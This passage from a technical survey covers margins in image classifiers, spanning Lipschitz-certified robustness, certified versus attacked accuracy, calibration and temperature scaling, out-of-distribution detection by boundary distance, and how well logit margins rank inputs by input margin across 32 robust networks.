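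One common loss subtracts $\sqrt2\,L\epsilon$ from the correct class's logit before applying cross-entropy, so that logit has to exceed the others by that much. GloRo, a method from 2021, instead adds an extra class whose logit is the runner-up's plus $\sqrt2\,L\epsilon$. If the extra class has the highest logit, the prediction is not certified at radius $\epsilon$, and training treats this as an error.

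Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant has too little capacity to enlarge the margin of every example at once. Their loss therefore gives less weight to examples whose margins are already large. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.284 with this loss and 0.258 with cross-entropy. Adding a term that encourages large margins on all examples gave 0.275 and spread the radii more widely.

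### Scores that equal the distance

Even with $L = 1$, a certificate falls short of the true margin wherever the score changes more slowly than the constant allows. Signed distance classifiers are designed to remove this gap for two-class problems, using the sign of a single score $F$ to determine the class. According to Brau and colleagues, if $F$ is smooth and its gradient has length exactly 1 on a region containing the boundary, then near the boundary $F(x)$ is the signed Euclidean distance to it, so $|F(x)|$ is the input margin.

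The two-feature network becomes such a classifier if the head multiplies the first feature by 1 instead of 10. The difference between its logits is then $x$, so the logit margins at 0.3 and −2 are 0.3 and 2. Every prediction stays the same, but the logit margin now equals the input margin at both points.

The equality need not hold far from the boundary. If one class occupies the interval from −1 to 1, the distance from a point $x$ in the interval to the boundary is $1 - |x|$. This function has a kink at 0, where the nearest boundary point switches from one end to the other, so no smooth score can match it near 0.

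### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\epsilon$. The classification must be correct because a wrong prediction can be stable too. The table gives certified accuracy as a percentage at three Euclidean radii for BRONet (Lai and colleagues) and LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues). Every network except the LipNeXt for ImageNet was also trained on images from a generative model.

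| Dataset | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (2025) | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet (2025) | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt (2026) | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet | BRONet (2025) | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2026) | 57.0 | 41.2 | Not reported | Not reported |

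Some of the progress comes from the additional images, which raised the certified accuracy of one LipNeXt network on CIFAR-10 from 73.2 to 79.2 percent at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for a radius of 1 on ImageNet. It reached a certified accuracy of 22.4 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for an earlier and much smaller network, but its accuracy on unchanged images was 41.0 percent, 16 points lower than that of their network for the smaller radius.

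These radii are small, and a Euclidean certificate is a poor way to obtain an $\ell_\infty$ guarantee. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 36/255 guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only 36/255 divided by $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.65/255. That is less than one brightness step per pixel value, while tests of $\ell_\infty$ robustness commonly use 8 steps.

### Certified, true and attacked accuracy

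True robust accuracy is usually too hard to compute, but two measurements enclose it. As Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, write it,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack},$$

with all three at the same radius and in the same norm. Certificates can miss robust images, and attacks can miss harmful perturbations. The difference between the outer two is the share of images that nobody has either certified or broken.

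Menon and colleagues report accuracy under AutoAttack at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 for several 1-Lipschitz or Lipschitz-bounded networks. The table pairs these results with certified accuracies at the same radius, in percent. CHORD LiResNet is a residual network from 2024.

| Dataset | Network | Certified | Under attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipShiFT | 63.2 | 65.0 | 1.8 |
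| CIFAR-10 | CHORD LiResNet | 78.1 | 82.3 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipShiFT | 34.1 | 37.0 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CHORD LiResNet | 50.1 | 55.5 | 5.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipShiFT | 28.1 | 32.1 | 4.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | CHORD LiResNet | 37.0 | 42.9 | 5.9 |

The certificates leave at most 6 percent of the images undecided, so a better method of certifying the same networks could improve the results only a little at this radius. For LipShiFT, Menon and colleagues multiply the network's Lipschitz constant by one minus the dropout rate, the share of units that training switches off at random. The bound is valid only if the network scales down its activations by the same factor when it makes predictions. Otherwise the constant is too small, and the certified accuracy may be too high.

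Networks with larger constants can have much looser certificates. Chiron and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with constants from 1 to 128. They certified at 36/255 but attacked at 0.5, so the two results do not bracket the true accuracy under attack at either distance. With $L = 1$, certified accuracy was 55.9 percent and accuracy on unchanged images was 63.1 percent. Accuracy under attack at 36/255 must lie between these values, so it exceeds certified accuracy by at most about 7 points.

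With $L = 128$, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was 0.8 percent, yet 32.8 percent of the images withstood AutoAttack at the larger radius of 0.5. The attacks should succeed no more often at 36/255, so the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack at that radius should be about 32 points or more. An ordinary network classified only 0.3 percent of the images correctly under the same attack at 0.5, so the network with $L = 128$ was far more resistant, although almost all of its certificates were too small to show it.

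Certified radii can be much smaller than input margins even when the bracket at one radius is narrow. In the two-feature network, the direct bounds certify both 0.3 and −2 at a radius of 0.15. Certified and true robust accuracy are equal at that radius, but the certified radius at −2 is a tenth of the true margin. Judging tightness for an individual input requires comparing its certified radius with the smallest successful perturbation that a search finds for it.

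The bracket can also be used to detect a false certificate, because accuracy under attack can never be lower than a valid certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that a formal check found in the original GloRo software. One network had a certified accuracy of 98.42 percent on MNIST at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius reduced its accuracy below that figure.

Power iteration, which estimates a layer's spectral norm by repeated multiplication, is a common cause of such errors. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large. Gram iteration avoids this by approaching from above. Rounding can also cause errors. Hu and colleagues train at low numerical precision with approximate updates and restore exact orthogonality only at the end of each pass through the data, so whether $L = 1$ is valid depends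 on the arithmetic of training as well as on the final division.

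## What each margin says about confidence

The probability a classifier assigns to its answer is largely the logit margin on a different scale. People read a high probability as a sign that the answer is right, the input is familiar, or the decision is robust, but it is much better evidence of correctness than of familiarity or robustness.

### From a logit margin to a probability

The softmax function gives the predicted class $i$ the probability

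$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-(f_i-f_j)}} .$$

With two classes, the sum has a single term and the margin determines the probability exactly: $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. In the two-feature network from the first section, the logit margins of 3 and 2 give probabilities of 95 and 88 percent. The network is therefore more confident at 0.3 than at −2, although −2 is farther from the boundary.

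With $K$ classes, the runner-up contributes exactly $e^{-m}$ to the sum, and every other rival contributes between zero and $e^{-m}$. This gives

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-m}} \;\le\; p_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} .$$

The lower limit applies when all the other classes tie, and the upper limit when the runner-up has nearly all the remaining probability. With ten classes and a margin of 2, the probability can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.88. The range narrows as the margin grows, and at a margin of 7 it is 0.992 to 0.999. Conversely, a probability of 0.99 with ten classes means a logit margin between 4.6 and 6.8.

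Confidence and logit margin can rank two inputs differently. If the top logit exceeds the second by 2 and the remaining classes have negligible probability, the top class has a probability of 0.88. If the top logit exceeds nine tied logits by 3, that probability is only 0.69.

### Right, familiar and stable

A prediction can be stable and wrong. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found many such predictions in a test on retinal scans. One network was right on 63 percent of the scans but kept its answer for 91 percent of slightly altered copies. Part of this gap between accuracy and stability came from a change in how common each diagnosis was. Healthy eyes made up 47 percent of the training scans but only a quarter of the test scans. Correcting for such differences closed about 40 percent of the gap.

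A prediction can also be correct but fragile, as were nearly all the predictions that Paiton and colleagues tested on a normally trained network. If an image belongs to none of the classes a network was trained to recognize, any class the network predicts is wrong, however large the margins are.

### Temperature scaling

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, predictions made with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If a bin holds 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.9 and 80 are right, its difference is 0.1.

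Temperature scaling corrects an overconfident or underconfident network after training. It divides all the logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the true labels of a held-out set the highest likelihood. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature $T$ preserves their order, so every decision and every input margin stays the same. The logit margin and the Lipschitz constant are both divided by $T$, so their ratio, and with it every certified radius, is also unchanged.

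In the two-feature network, a temperature of 2 lowers the probabilities from 95 and 88 percent to 82 and 73 percent but leaves the input margins at 0.3 and 2. Both probabilities approach 50 percent as the temperature rises and 100 percent as it falls toward zero.

With more than two classes, the temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. In the ten-class example above, the input with one serious rival initially has the higher confidence, 0.88 to 0.69. At $T = 1/4$ the probabilities are 0.9997 and 0.9999, and the order reverses. As the temperature approaches zero, the ranking by confidence becomes the same as the ranking by logit margin. The effect is usually small in practice.

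### Lipschitz Scaling Training

Temperature scaling changes the Lipschitz constant of a trained network without moving its decision boundary. Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST), a method by Chiron and colleagues, adjusts the constant during training, when the boundary can still move.

1. Train for one pass through the data with the Lipschitz constant limited to $L$.
2. Find the best temperature $T^*$ on a held-out tenth of the training data.
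3. Replace $L$ with $L/T^*$ and repeat. An overconfident network gets a tighter limit, and an underconfident one gets a looser limit.
4. When $L$ has varied by less than 0.1 percent over 30 passes, fix it and continue training on all the data.

On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final constants within 3 percent of each other. The constant settled at 34.66 on CIFAR-10, 24.96 on CIFAR-100 and 14.72 on Tiny ImageNet. It also depends on the architecture and training method, so these values do not apply to other settings.

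Calibrating a 1-Lipschitz network does not show which Lipschitz constant to train with for the best calibration. On CIFAR-10, multiplying such a network's logits by about 1.85 calibrated it best, but among networks trained with different fixed constants, the best calibrated had a constant of about 32. A looser limit lets the network learn different, more accurate decisions, which justify higher confidence.

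The table compares networks on CIFAR-10, with all results in percent. The attack is AutoAttack at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, and the certified radius is 36/255. The last row shows results with an offset added to the training loss to require larger logit margins.

| Network | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 93.0 | 4.7 | 0.3 | Not computed |
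| Adversarial training | 87.0 | 7.7 | 61.9 | Not computed |
| Fixed $L = 1$ | 63.1 | 23.0 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| Fixed $L = 4$ | 78.2 | 13.5 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| Fixed $L = 32$ | 86.7 | 1.6 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| LiST | 86.6 | 0.8 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| LiST with offset | 76.9 | 1.2 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

LiST had the lowest calibration error, but none of the other networks received temperature scaling, which could have improved their calibration without affecting their robustness. The network with $L = 4$ was underconfident, yet its accuracy and certified accuracy were close to those of LiST with an offset. Scaling its logits up might have made it almost as well calibrated.

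The advantage over a fixed constant of 32 is also uncertain. A second table in the paper lists a CIFAR-10 network with the same final constant of 34.66, but with a calibration error of 1.3 percent and a certified accuracy of only 25.8 percent. LiST removes the need to train many networks with different constants, although one run on CIFAR-10 took about 2,200 passes through the data. Choosing a constant for good calibration is reasonable, but Chiron and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't necessarily give the highest certified robustness.

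On the harder datasets, calibration remained good while certified accuracy was low. The calibration error was 1.6 percent on CIFAR-100, with a certified accuracy of 10.4 percent, and 2.1 percent on Tiny ImageNet, with a certified accuracy of 12.9 percent.

### Whether stability helps to find mistakes

If fragile predictions are more often wrong, testing stability might reveal errors that confidence doesn't. Kalita and Singh altered each image in six mild ways: a two-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, light blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines the share of altered copies that keep the original label with how little the confidence changes.

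A score's AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, the AUROC was 0.876 for softmax confidence, 0.874 for the logit margin and 0.819 for consistency, which requires seven passes through the network instead of one. Temperature scaling changed the AUROC of softmax confidence by at most 0.001 on any dataset.

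The inequality behind the Lipschitz certificate helps explain why consistency adds so little. An alteration that moves the logits by a vector $\Delta$ can flip the label only if $m(x) \le \sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$. The original prediction already provides $m(x)$, so the label's stability can add information only through $\Delta$. Among images with similar margins, Kalita and Singh found that the size of $\Delta$ separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515.

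The inequality is more useful for predicting stability itself. The threshold for the margin is the 951st smallest value of $\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$ across 1,000 unlabelled images, where $\Delta$ is the change in an image's logits under whichever of the six alterations moves them most. For a new image from the same source, the probability that its margin exceeds the threshold and one of the alterations still changes its predicted class is at most 5 percent. This bound held in all 84 runs. It applies only to the six alterations, so it gives no guarantee against an adversarial perturbation.

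Consistency did better at detecting images that an attacker had already manipulated. On 14 CIFAR-10 networks, it separated clean images from those altered by $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 2/255 with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. A value below 0.5 means attacked images tended to receive higher confidence than clean ones. An attacker who knows about the test can also make the new prediction stable, but such attacks succeed much less often.

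A Lipschitz constant limits how far an attack can move confidence. With two classes, the probability changes by at most a quarter of the change in the logit gap, so a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ changes it by at most $\sqrt2\,L\epsilon/4$. For $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 36/255$, this limit is 5 percentage points. *CalCErt* (2026) combines such a Lipschitz limit with the measured calibration in each confidence bin to bound how much calibration can worsen under attack in medical image classification.

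### Calibration at different distances from the boundary

The input margin might still reveal errors that mild alterations do not, because mild alterations do not measure it. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) estimated the margin directly in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* by searching for the smallest Euclidean perturbation that changed each prediction. They sorted the test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by the size of this perturbation and divided each set into ten equal groups.

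Accuracy and confidence both rose with distance from the boundary, but confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. The gap was largest for easily perturbed images and close to zero for the most robust ones. On ImageNet, however, the group nearest the boundary was fairly well calibrated. Probabilities for easily perturbed images also varied more when Qin and colleagues trained the same network five times.

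These results suggest that a given confidence is less trustworthy near the boundary. They do not show how much the input margin adds for an individual prediction, because the groups differ in confidence as well as distance. A direct test would compare images with the same confidence and different input margins, much as Kalita and Singh compared images with the same logit margin.

Qin and colleagues used this pattern in training by giving the easily perturbed images softer labels, such as 90 percent for the correct class instead of 100. They adjusted the softening for each group of images according to how overconfident the model was on that group in held-out data. This improved calibration more than softening all labels equally, especially on images that differed from the training data.

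### Confidence after adversarial training

Adversarial training increases input margins, so it might improve calibration too. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 adversarially trained networks with normally trained networks of the same architectures. The adversarially trained networks were generally less confident, including when they were wrong. But some of them were also trained on extra data, so the training method was not the only difference.

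The paper also reports average calibration errors on CIFAR-10 of 0.67 for the normally trained networks and 0.19 for the others. The first figure is too large to be the usual calibration error, which would be about 0.07 for a network that is right on 93 percent of images and almost certain of every answer. The paper's definition includes an exponent that can give the worst-calibrated predictions more weight, which may explain the difference.

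Later results do not support the claim that adversarial training generally improves calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 326 ImageNet models and found no statistically significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration. Across 11 architectures, the average calibration error was 0.0056 after standard training and 0.0068 after adversarial training, but the statistical evidence for the difference was weak.

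A network can become less confident and worse calibrated at the same time. In the experiments of Chiron and colleagues, adversarial training lowered average confidence on CIFAR-10 from about 97.7 to 94.6 percent and accuracy from 93.0 to 87.0 percent. Accuracy fell more than confidence, so the network became more overconfident. Temperature scaling could correct much of this while keeping the larger input margins.

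### Rising confidence far from the data

None of the three margins measures how close an input is to the training data. In the two-feature network, moving an input from −2 to −20 raises the probability from 88 percent to more than 99.999999 percent and the input margin from 2 to 20, even if the training data contains nothing beyond −3.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in ReLU networks generally. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, and $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the gap between the logits of classes $i$ and $j$ is

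$$f_i(\alpha x)-f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_i-v_j)^\top x + a_i-a_j ,$$

where $v_i$ and $a_i$ are the slope and constant term of class $i$'s logit in that region. If no two classes have the same slope, then for almost every $x$ one class gains on all the others without limit, and its probability approaches 1. The input margin also grows without limit along almost every such path, because the path moves ever deeper into a region where the same class wins.

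Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because with the logits divided by any fixed $T$, the input only has to be farther away to reach the same confidence.

Pixel values have limits, so the theorem does not directly apply to valid images. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until the network was 99.9 percent confident. The median factor was 1.5 on MNIST and 8.1 on CIFAR-10, and the scaling usually took pixels outside their valid range. But their CIFAR-10 network was already overconfident on valid images. Its average confidence was 80 percent on photographs of house numbers and 83 percent on smoothed noise, compared with 95 percent on CIFAR-10 test images.

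They then trained a network to be unsure about noise images and nearby inputs. Confidence fell to 26 percent on house numbers and to 10 percent, the minimum for ten classes, on noise. It stayed at 76 percent on CIFAR-100 images, which look more like the training data, so training on noise did not make the network unsure about all unfamiliar images. Extreme inputs could still produce near-certainty, although the median factor rose to 45. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead changes the architecture and proves that adding a suitable class can keep the original classes from reaching arbitrarily high confidence far from the data.

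### Boundary distance as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

Feature-space distances can help to detect unfamiliar inputs if one allows for their growth away from the data. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, found that familiar images tend to have features farther from the decision boundaries than unfamiliar ones. But the distances also increase as features move away from the average of the training features, $\mu$. Their detector, fDBD, therefore divides the average boundary distance by the distance from $\mu$:

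$$s(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert_2\;\lVert h(x)-\mu\rVert_2} .$$

A low score suggests an unfamiliar input. Suppose a familiar image has an average boundary distance of 5 and is 10 from $\mu$, while an unfamiliar one has an average boundary distance of 8 and is 20 from $\mu$. The unfamiliar image is farther from the boundaries, but its score is 8/20 = 0.4, lower than the familiar image's 5/10 = 0.5. Dividing by the distance from $\mu$ also cancels any factor that rescales all the features equally.

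Liu and Qin tested the detector on four sets of unfamiliar images for each network. The AUROC is the probability that a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones.

| Familiar data | Detector | AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
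| CIFAR-10 | Softmax confidence | 0.901 | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 | fDBD | 0.942 | 31% |
| ImageNet | Softmax confidence | 0.820 | 67% |
| ImageNet | fDBD | 0.893 | 51% |

Computing the score added no measurable time to a prediction on CIFAR-10. A detector that ignores the boundaries and measures the distance to nearby training features did equally well there, with an AUROC of 0.942, but reached only 0.850 on ImageNet.

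Both parts of the formula matter. On ImageNet, the average boundary distance alone had an AUROC of 0.865, and the distance from $\mu$ alone had 0.518, barely better than guessing. Averaging over all rival classes also worked better than using only the distance to the nearest boundary, which is the feature-space margin. That margin therefore leaves out information that helps to recognise unfamiliar images.

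## Testing whether the logit margin ranks inputs by their input margin

Some uses of a margin require only a ranking of inputs. For example, someone deciding which predictions to check first needs to know which inputs are closest to the decision boundary, but not how close they are. The logit margin is enough for this if it ranks inputs in the same order as the input margin. Ngnawé and colleagues named this property margin consistency and measured how closely 32 networks satisfy it.

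### The definition and the theorem

A network is margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs,

$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{in}}(x_2) \iff m(x_1) \le m(x_2).$$

The two-feature network from the first section fails this test because its input margin is larger at −2 than at 0.3, but its logit margin is smaller. A network can pass without the two margins being proportional. For example, a network whose logit margin is always the square of its input margin is margin-consistent.

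An input is fragile at size $\epsilon$ if its input margin is at most $\epsilon$, and robust otherwise. A threshold $\lambda$ separates fragile from robust inputs if the inputs with logit margins of at most $\lambda$ are exactly the fragile ones. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that a network is margin-consistent exactly when such a threshold exists for every finite set of inputs and every $\epsilon$.

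Suppose first that the network is margin-consistent. Take the fragile input with the largest input margin and let $\lambda$ be its logit margin. The other fragile inputs have input margins no larger than that input's, so their logit margins are at most $\lambda$. Every robust input has a larger input margin, so its logit margin is above $\lambda$. If no input is fragile at size $\epsilon$, any $\lambda$ below all the logit margins works.

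For the converse, suppose $x_1$ is farther from the boundary than $x_2$ but has a logit margin no larger than that of $x_2$. Let $\epsilon$ be the input margin of $x_2$, so that $x_2$ is fragile and $x_1$ is robust. Any threshold high enough to flag $x_2$ also flags $x_1$, so no threshold separates them. In the two-feature network with $\epsilon = 0.3$, a threshold that flags the input 0.3 must be at least 3, so it also flags −2, whose logit margin is 2.

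The converse has a small gap when two inputs are equally far from the boundary but have different logit margins. The network is then not margin-consistent by the definition, but a threshold never has to separate the two inputs because they are fragile at the same perturbation sizes. Separation is possible exactly when an input with a larger input margin always has a larger logit margin. The first half of the proof still works under this condition if $\lambda$ is the largest logit margin among the fragile inputs.

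When inputs have equal logit margins but different input margins, no threshold on the logit margin can tell them apart. Complete neural collapse would cause this within each class.

### Kendall's correlation on five inputs

Real networks are never perfectly margin-consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues used the Kendall rank correlation to measure how well the logit margin and input margin agree. It compares every pair of inputs and counts how often the two margins put the pair in the same order. Here are five invented inputs, sorted by input margin.

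| Input | Input margin ($\ell_\infty$) | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/255 | 0.5 |
| B | 5/255 | 1.8 |
| C | 7/255 | 1.2 |
| D | 10/255 | 2.5 |
| E | 14/255 | 2.1 |

Five inputs make ten pairs. The logit margins reverse B and C, and also D and E, but they agree with the input margins on the other eight pairs. The correlation is the number of agreements minus the number of reversals, divided by the number of pairs:

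$$\tau = \frac{8-2}{10} = 0.6 .$$

Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, which is 80 percent here. A correlation of zero means half the pairs agree, as they would by chance.

How well a threshold works also depends on the perturbation size. At 8/255, inputs A, B and C are fragile while D and E are robust, so any threshold between 1.8 and 2.1 separates them perfectly. At 6/255, C is also robust, and no threshold separates them perfectly because C has a smaller logit margin than B, which is still fragile.

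The AUROC of such a detector is the probability that a randomly chosen robust input has a larger logit margin than a randomly chosen fragile one. It uses only the pairs with one input on each side of $\epsilon$. In the example, it is 1 at $\epsilon = 8/255$ and 5/6 (about 0.83) at $\epsilon = 6/255$. Kendall's correlation uses every pair, including pairs of inputs at almost the same distance, which are easy to put in the wrong order. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC even when the logit margin puts many pairs in the wrong order.

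### Results for 32 robust networks

The study covered 19 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 13 trained on CIFAR-100. Most came from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations. They included convolutional networks and a few transformers. Ngnawé and colleagues also trained some ResNet-18 networks using variants of adversarial training.

They measured $\ell_\infty$ distances for all 10,000 test images with FAB, without limiting the perturbation size. The resulting robust accuracies were on average close to AutoAttack's at 8/255, but the correlation also depends on distances much larger or smaller than that. Errors in FAB's search that are unrelated to the logit margin would tend to bring the correlation closer to zero.

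On CIFAR-10, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of the 19 networks, so the two margins ranked 84 to 91 percent of image pairs in the same order. The exceptions were one network from *MMA Training* (Ding et al., 2018), at 0.28, and one from *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu et al., 2023), at 0.43. On CIFAR-100, all 13 correlations were between 0.74 and 0.85.

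The table includes two smaller tests, one on ImageNet and one with networks trained for robustness in the Euclidean norm. The last column gives the share of robust images wrongly flagged by a threshold high enough to catch 95 percent of the fragile ones.

| Networks | Perturbation size | Correlation | AUROC | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 networks | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.930 to 0.979 | 13 to 33% |
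| CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.28 | 0.675 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.944 to 0.980 | 12 to 30% |
| ImageNet, 5 networks | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.910 to 0.963 | 25 to 36% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 networks | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.956 to 0.990 | 6 to 22% |

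For most of these networks, the logit margin detects fragile images well but imperfectly. Even for the best $\ell_\infty$ network, detecting 95 percent of the fragile images means wrongly flagging about one in eight robust ones.

The network by Xu and colleagues has a much higher AUROC than the one by Ding and colleagues, but when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the fragile images, almost the same share of robust images is flagged for both. Many fragile images have large logit margins, so the threshold must be high to include them, and most of the robust images fall below it for both networks.

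Ngnawé and colleagues also varied the perturbation size from 2/255 to 32/255 for one CIFAR-10 network and one CIFAR-100 network, and the AUROC stayed between 0.97 and 0.99. These two networks had the highest correlations on their datasets (one of them in a tie), so the AUROC may vary more with perturbation size for networks with lower correlations.

Each ImageNet correlation was computed from only 1,000 images per network, so chance alone could shift it by a few hundredths. The lowest correlation, 0.63, came from a vision transformer with convolutional first layers, which was also the most robust of the five networks. The other four were ResNets, with correlations of at least 0.73. One transformer is not enough to attribute the lower correlation to the architecture, especially since a transformer on CIFAR-100 reached 0.81.

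A network's robust accuracy does not indicate how well its logit margins rank inputs. On CIFAR-10, the network with the highest robust accuracy (67.7 percent) had a correlation of 0.73, and the network with the lowest (36.9 percent) had a correlation of 0.75. The network by Xu and colleagues had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 networks and the second-lowest correlation.

### What the exact feature-space margin adds

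As reported in the first section, replacing the logit margin with the exact feature-space margin changed the correlation by at most 0.04. The largest change was in Ding and colleagues' network, where the correlation improved from 0.28 to 0.32. Uneven spacing therefore explains little of that network's failure, and most of the disagreement must arise in the feature extractor.

The effect is more noticeable in the detection results, although Ngnawé and colleagues consider it negligible. At the threshold that catches 95 percent of fragile images, the exact margin flagged fewer robust images on 12 of the 13 CIFAR-10 networks they compared, a reduction of 1 to 5 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 the reduction was less than 1 point, and a few networks did slightly worse with the exact margin. Since the distances between class weights can be computed once and stored, the exact margin is worth trying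 when false alarms are a serious problem.

### Two networks trained to enlarge input margins

The network with a correlation of 0.28 is from Ding and colleagues, but it is mislabelled as Wu and colleagues' in the study's main results table. The attribution is correct in the text and another table, and the network's accuracy on unchanged images, 84.36 percent, matches the figure that Ding and colleagues give for their network MMA-32.

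Both outliers come from training methods that estimate each image's distance to the boundary and try to increase it. Ding and colleagues enlarge the margin of every correctly classified image up to a cap, which was 32/255 for MMA-32. Xu and colleagues prioritize the images with the smallest margins. Standard adversarial training instead uses the same maximum perturbation for every image.

Training aimed at increasing the input margin makes the logit margin a worse guide to it. Such training can move the boundary away from an image by making the logit gap fall more slowly on the way to the boundary, without raising the logit margin at the image itself. If this effect is stronger for some images than others, the rankings by logit margin and input margin will diverge.

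Ding and colleagues trained a network only on perturbed copies of the images it classified correctly. Along paths from images to their perturbed copies, its logit gap changed less than that of a network with standard adversarial training. Adding the ordinary loss on unchanged images made the gap change faster along most of these paths. MMA-32 includes this added loss, so their observation makes the explanation plausible but does not confirm it for this outlier.

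Inaccurate distances could also have contributed to the low correlation. Ding and colleagues found that flat regions made their attack less effective. MMA-32's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 47.2 percent under their own attacks but 41.4 percent under AutoAttack. If FAB also missed nearby boundary points, it overestimated some distances, which would probably lower the measured correlation. Measurement error cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a small network that Ngnawé and colleagues trained on MMA-32's features predicted the measured distances with a correlation of 0.57.

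The two outliers show that training a network to be robust does not guarantee that its logit margins rank inputs well. They are much weaker evidence that enlarging input margins causes the problem. If the training objective made no difference, the chance of two given networks taking the bottom two places out of 19 would be 1 in 171. That is suggestive, but the explanation came from looking at the outliers, so the calculation overstates the evidence for it.

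Another network by Ding and colleagues, trained for the Euclidean norm, is a partial counterexample. Its correlation of 0.66 was the lowest among the ten Euclidean networks, but only slightly below the next lowest, 0.69. Establishing the cause would require training networks with the same architecture and data under different objectives, repeating each run several times, and comparing the correlations.

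### Why a Lipschitz bound is not enough

Rearranging the Lipschitz certificate gives $m(x) \le b\,d_{\text{in}}(x)$, where $b$ limits how fast the logit gap can fall. As Ngnawé and colleagues point out, this bound doesn't force the two margins to rank inputs in the same order. With $b = 10$, inputs with input margins of 1 and 2 may have logit margins of up to 10 and 20. Logit margins of 8 and 3 satisfy both limits but rank the inputs in the wrong order.

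The bound prevents an input near the boundary from having a very large logit margin, but it allows a distant input to have a small one. Ruling this out requires a lower bound as well. Suppose there are positive numbers $a$ and $b$ such that every input satisfies

$$a\,d_{\text{in}}(x) \;\le\; m(x) \;\le\; b\,d_{\text{in}}(x).$$

Now take two inputs whose logit margins differ by more than a factor of $b/a$, so that $m(x_1) > (b/a)\,m(x_2)$. The upper bound for $x_1$ and the lower bound for $x_2$ then give

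$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1) \;\ge\; \frac{m(x_1)}{b} \;>\; \frac{m(x_2)}{a} \;\ge\; d_{\text{in}}(x_2),$$

so $x_1$ is certainly farther from the boundary. If the logit margins differ by a smaller factor, the bounds allow either order. When $a = b$, the two margins are proportional and every pair is in the right order.

In the two-feature network, the logit margin is 10 times the input margin for positive inputs and equal to it for negative ones, so $a = 1$ and $b = 10$. Two logit margins therefore guarantee the order of the input margins only if they differ by more than a factor of 10. The logit margins at the inputs 0.3 and −2 are 3 and 2, which differ by a factor of only 1.5.

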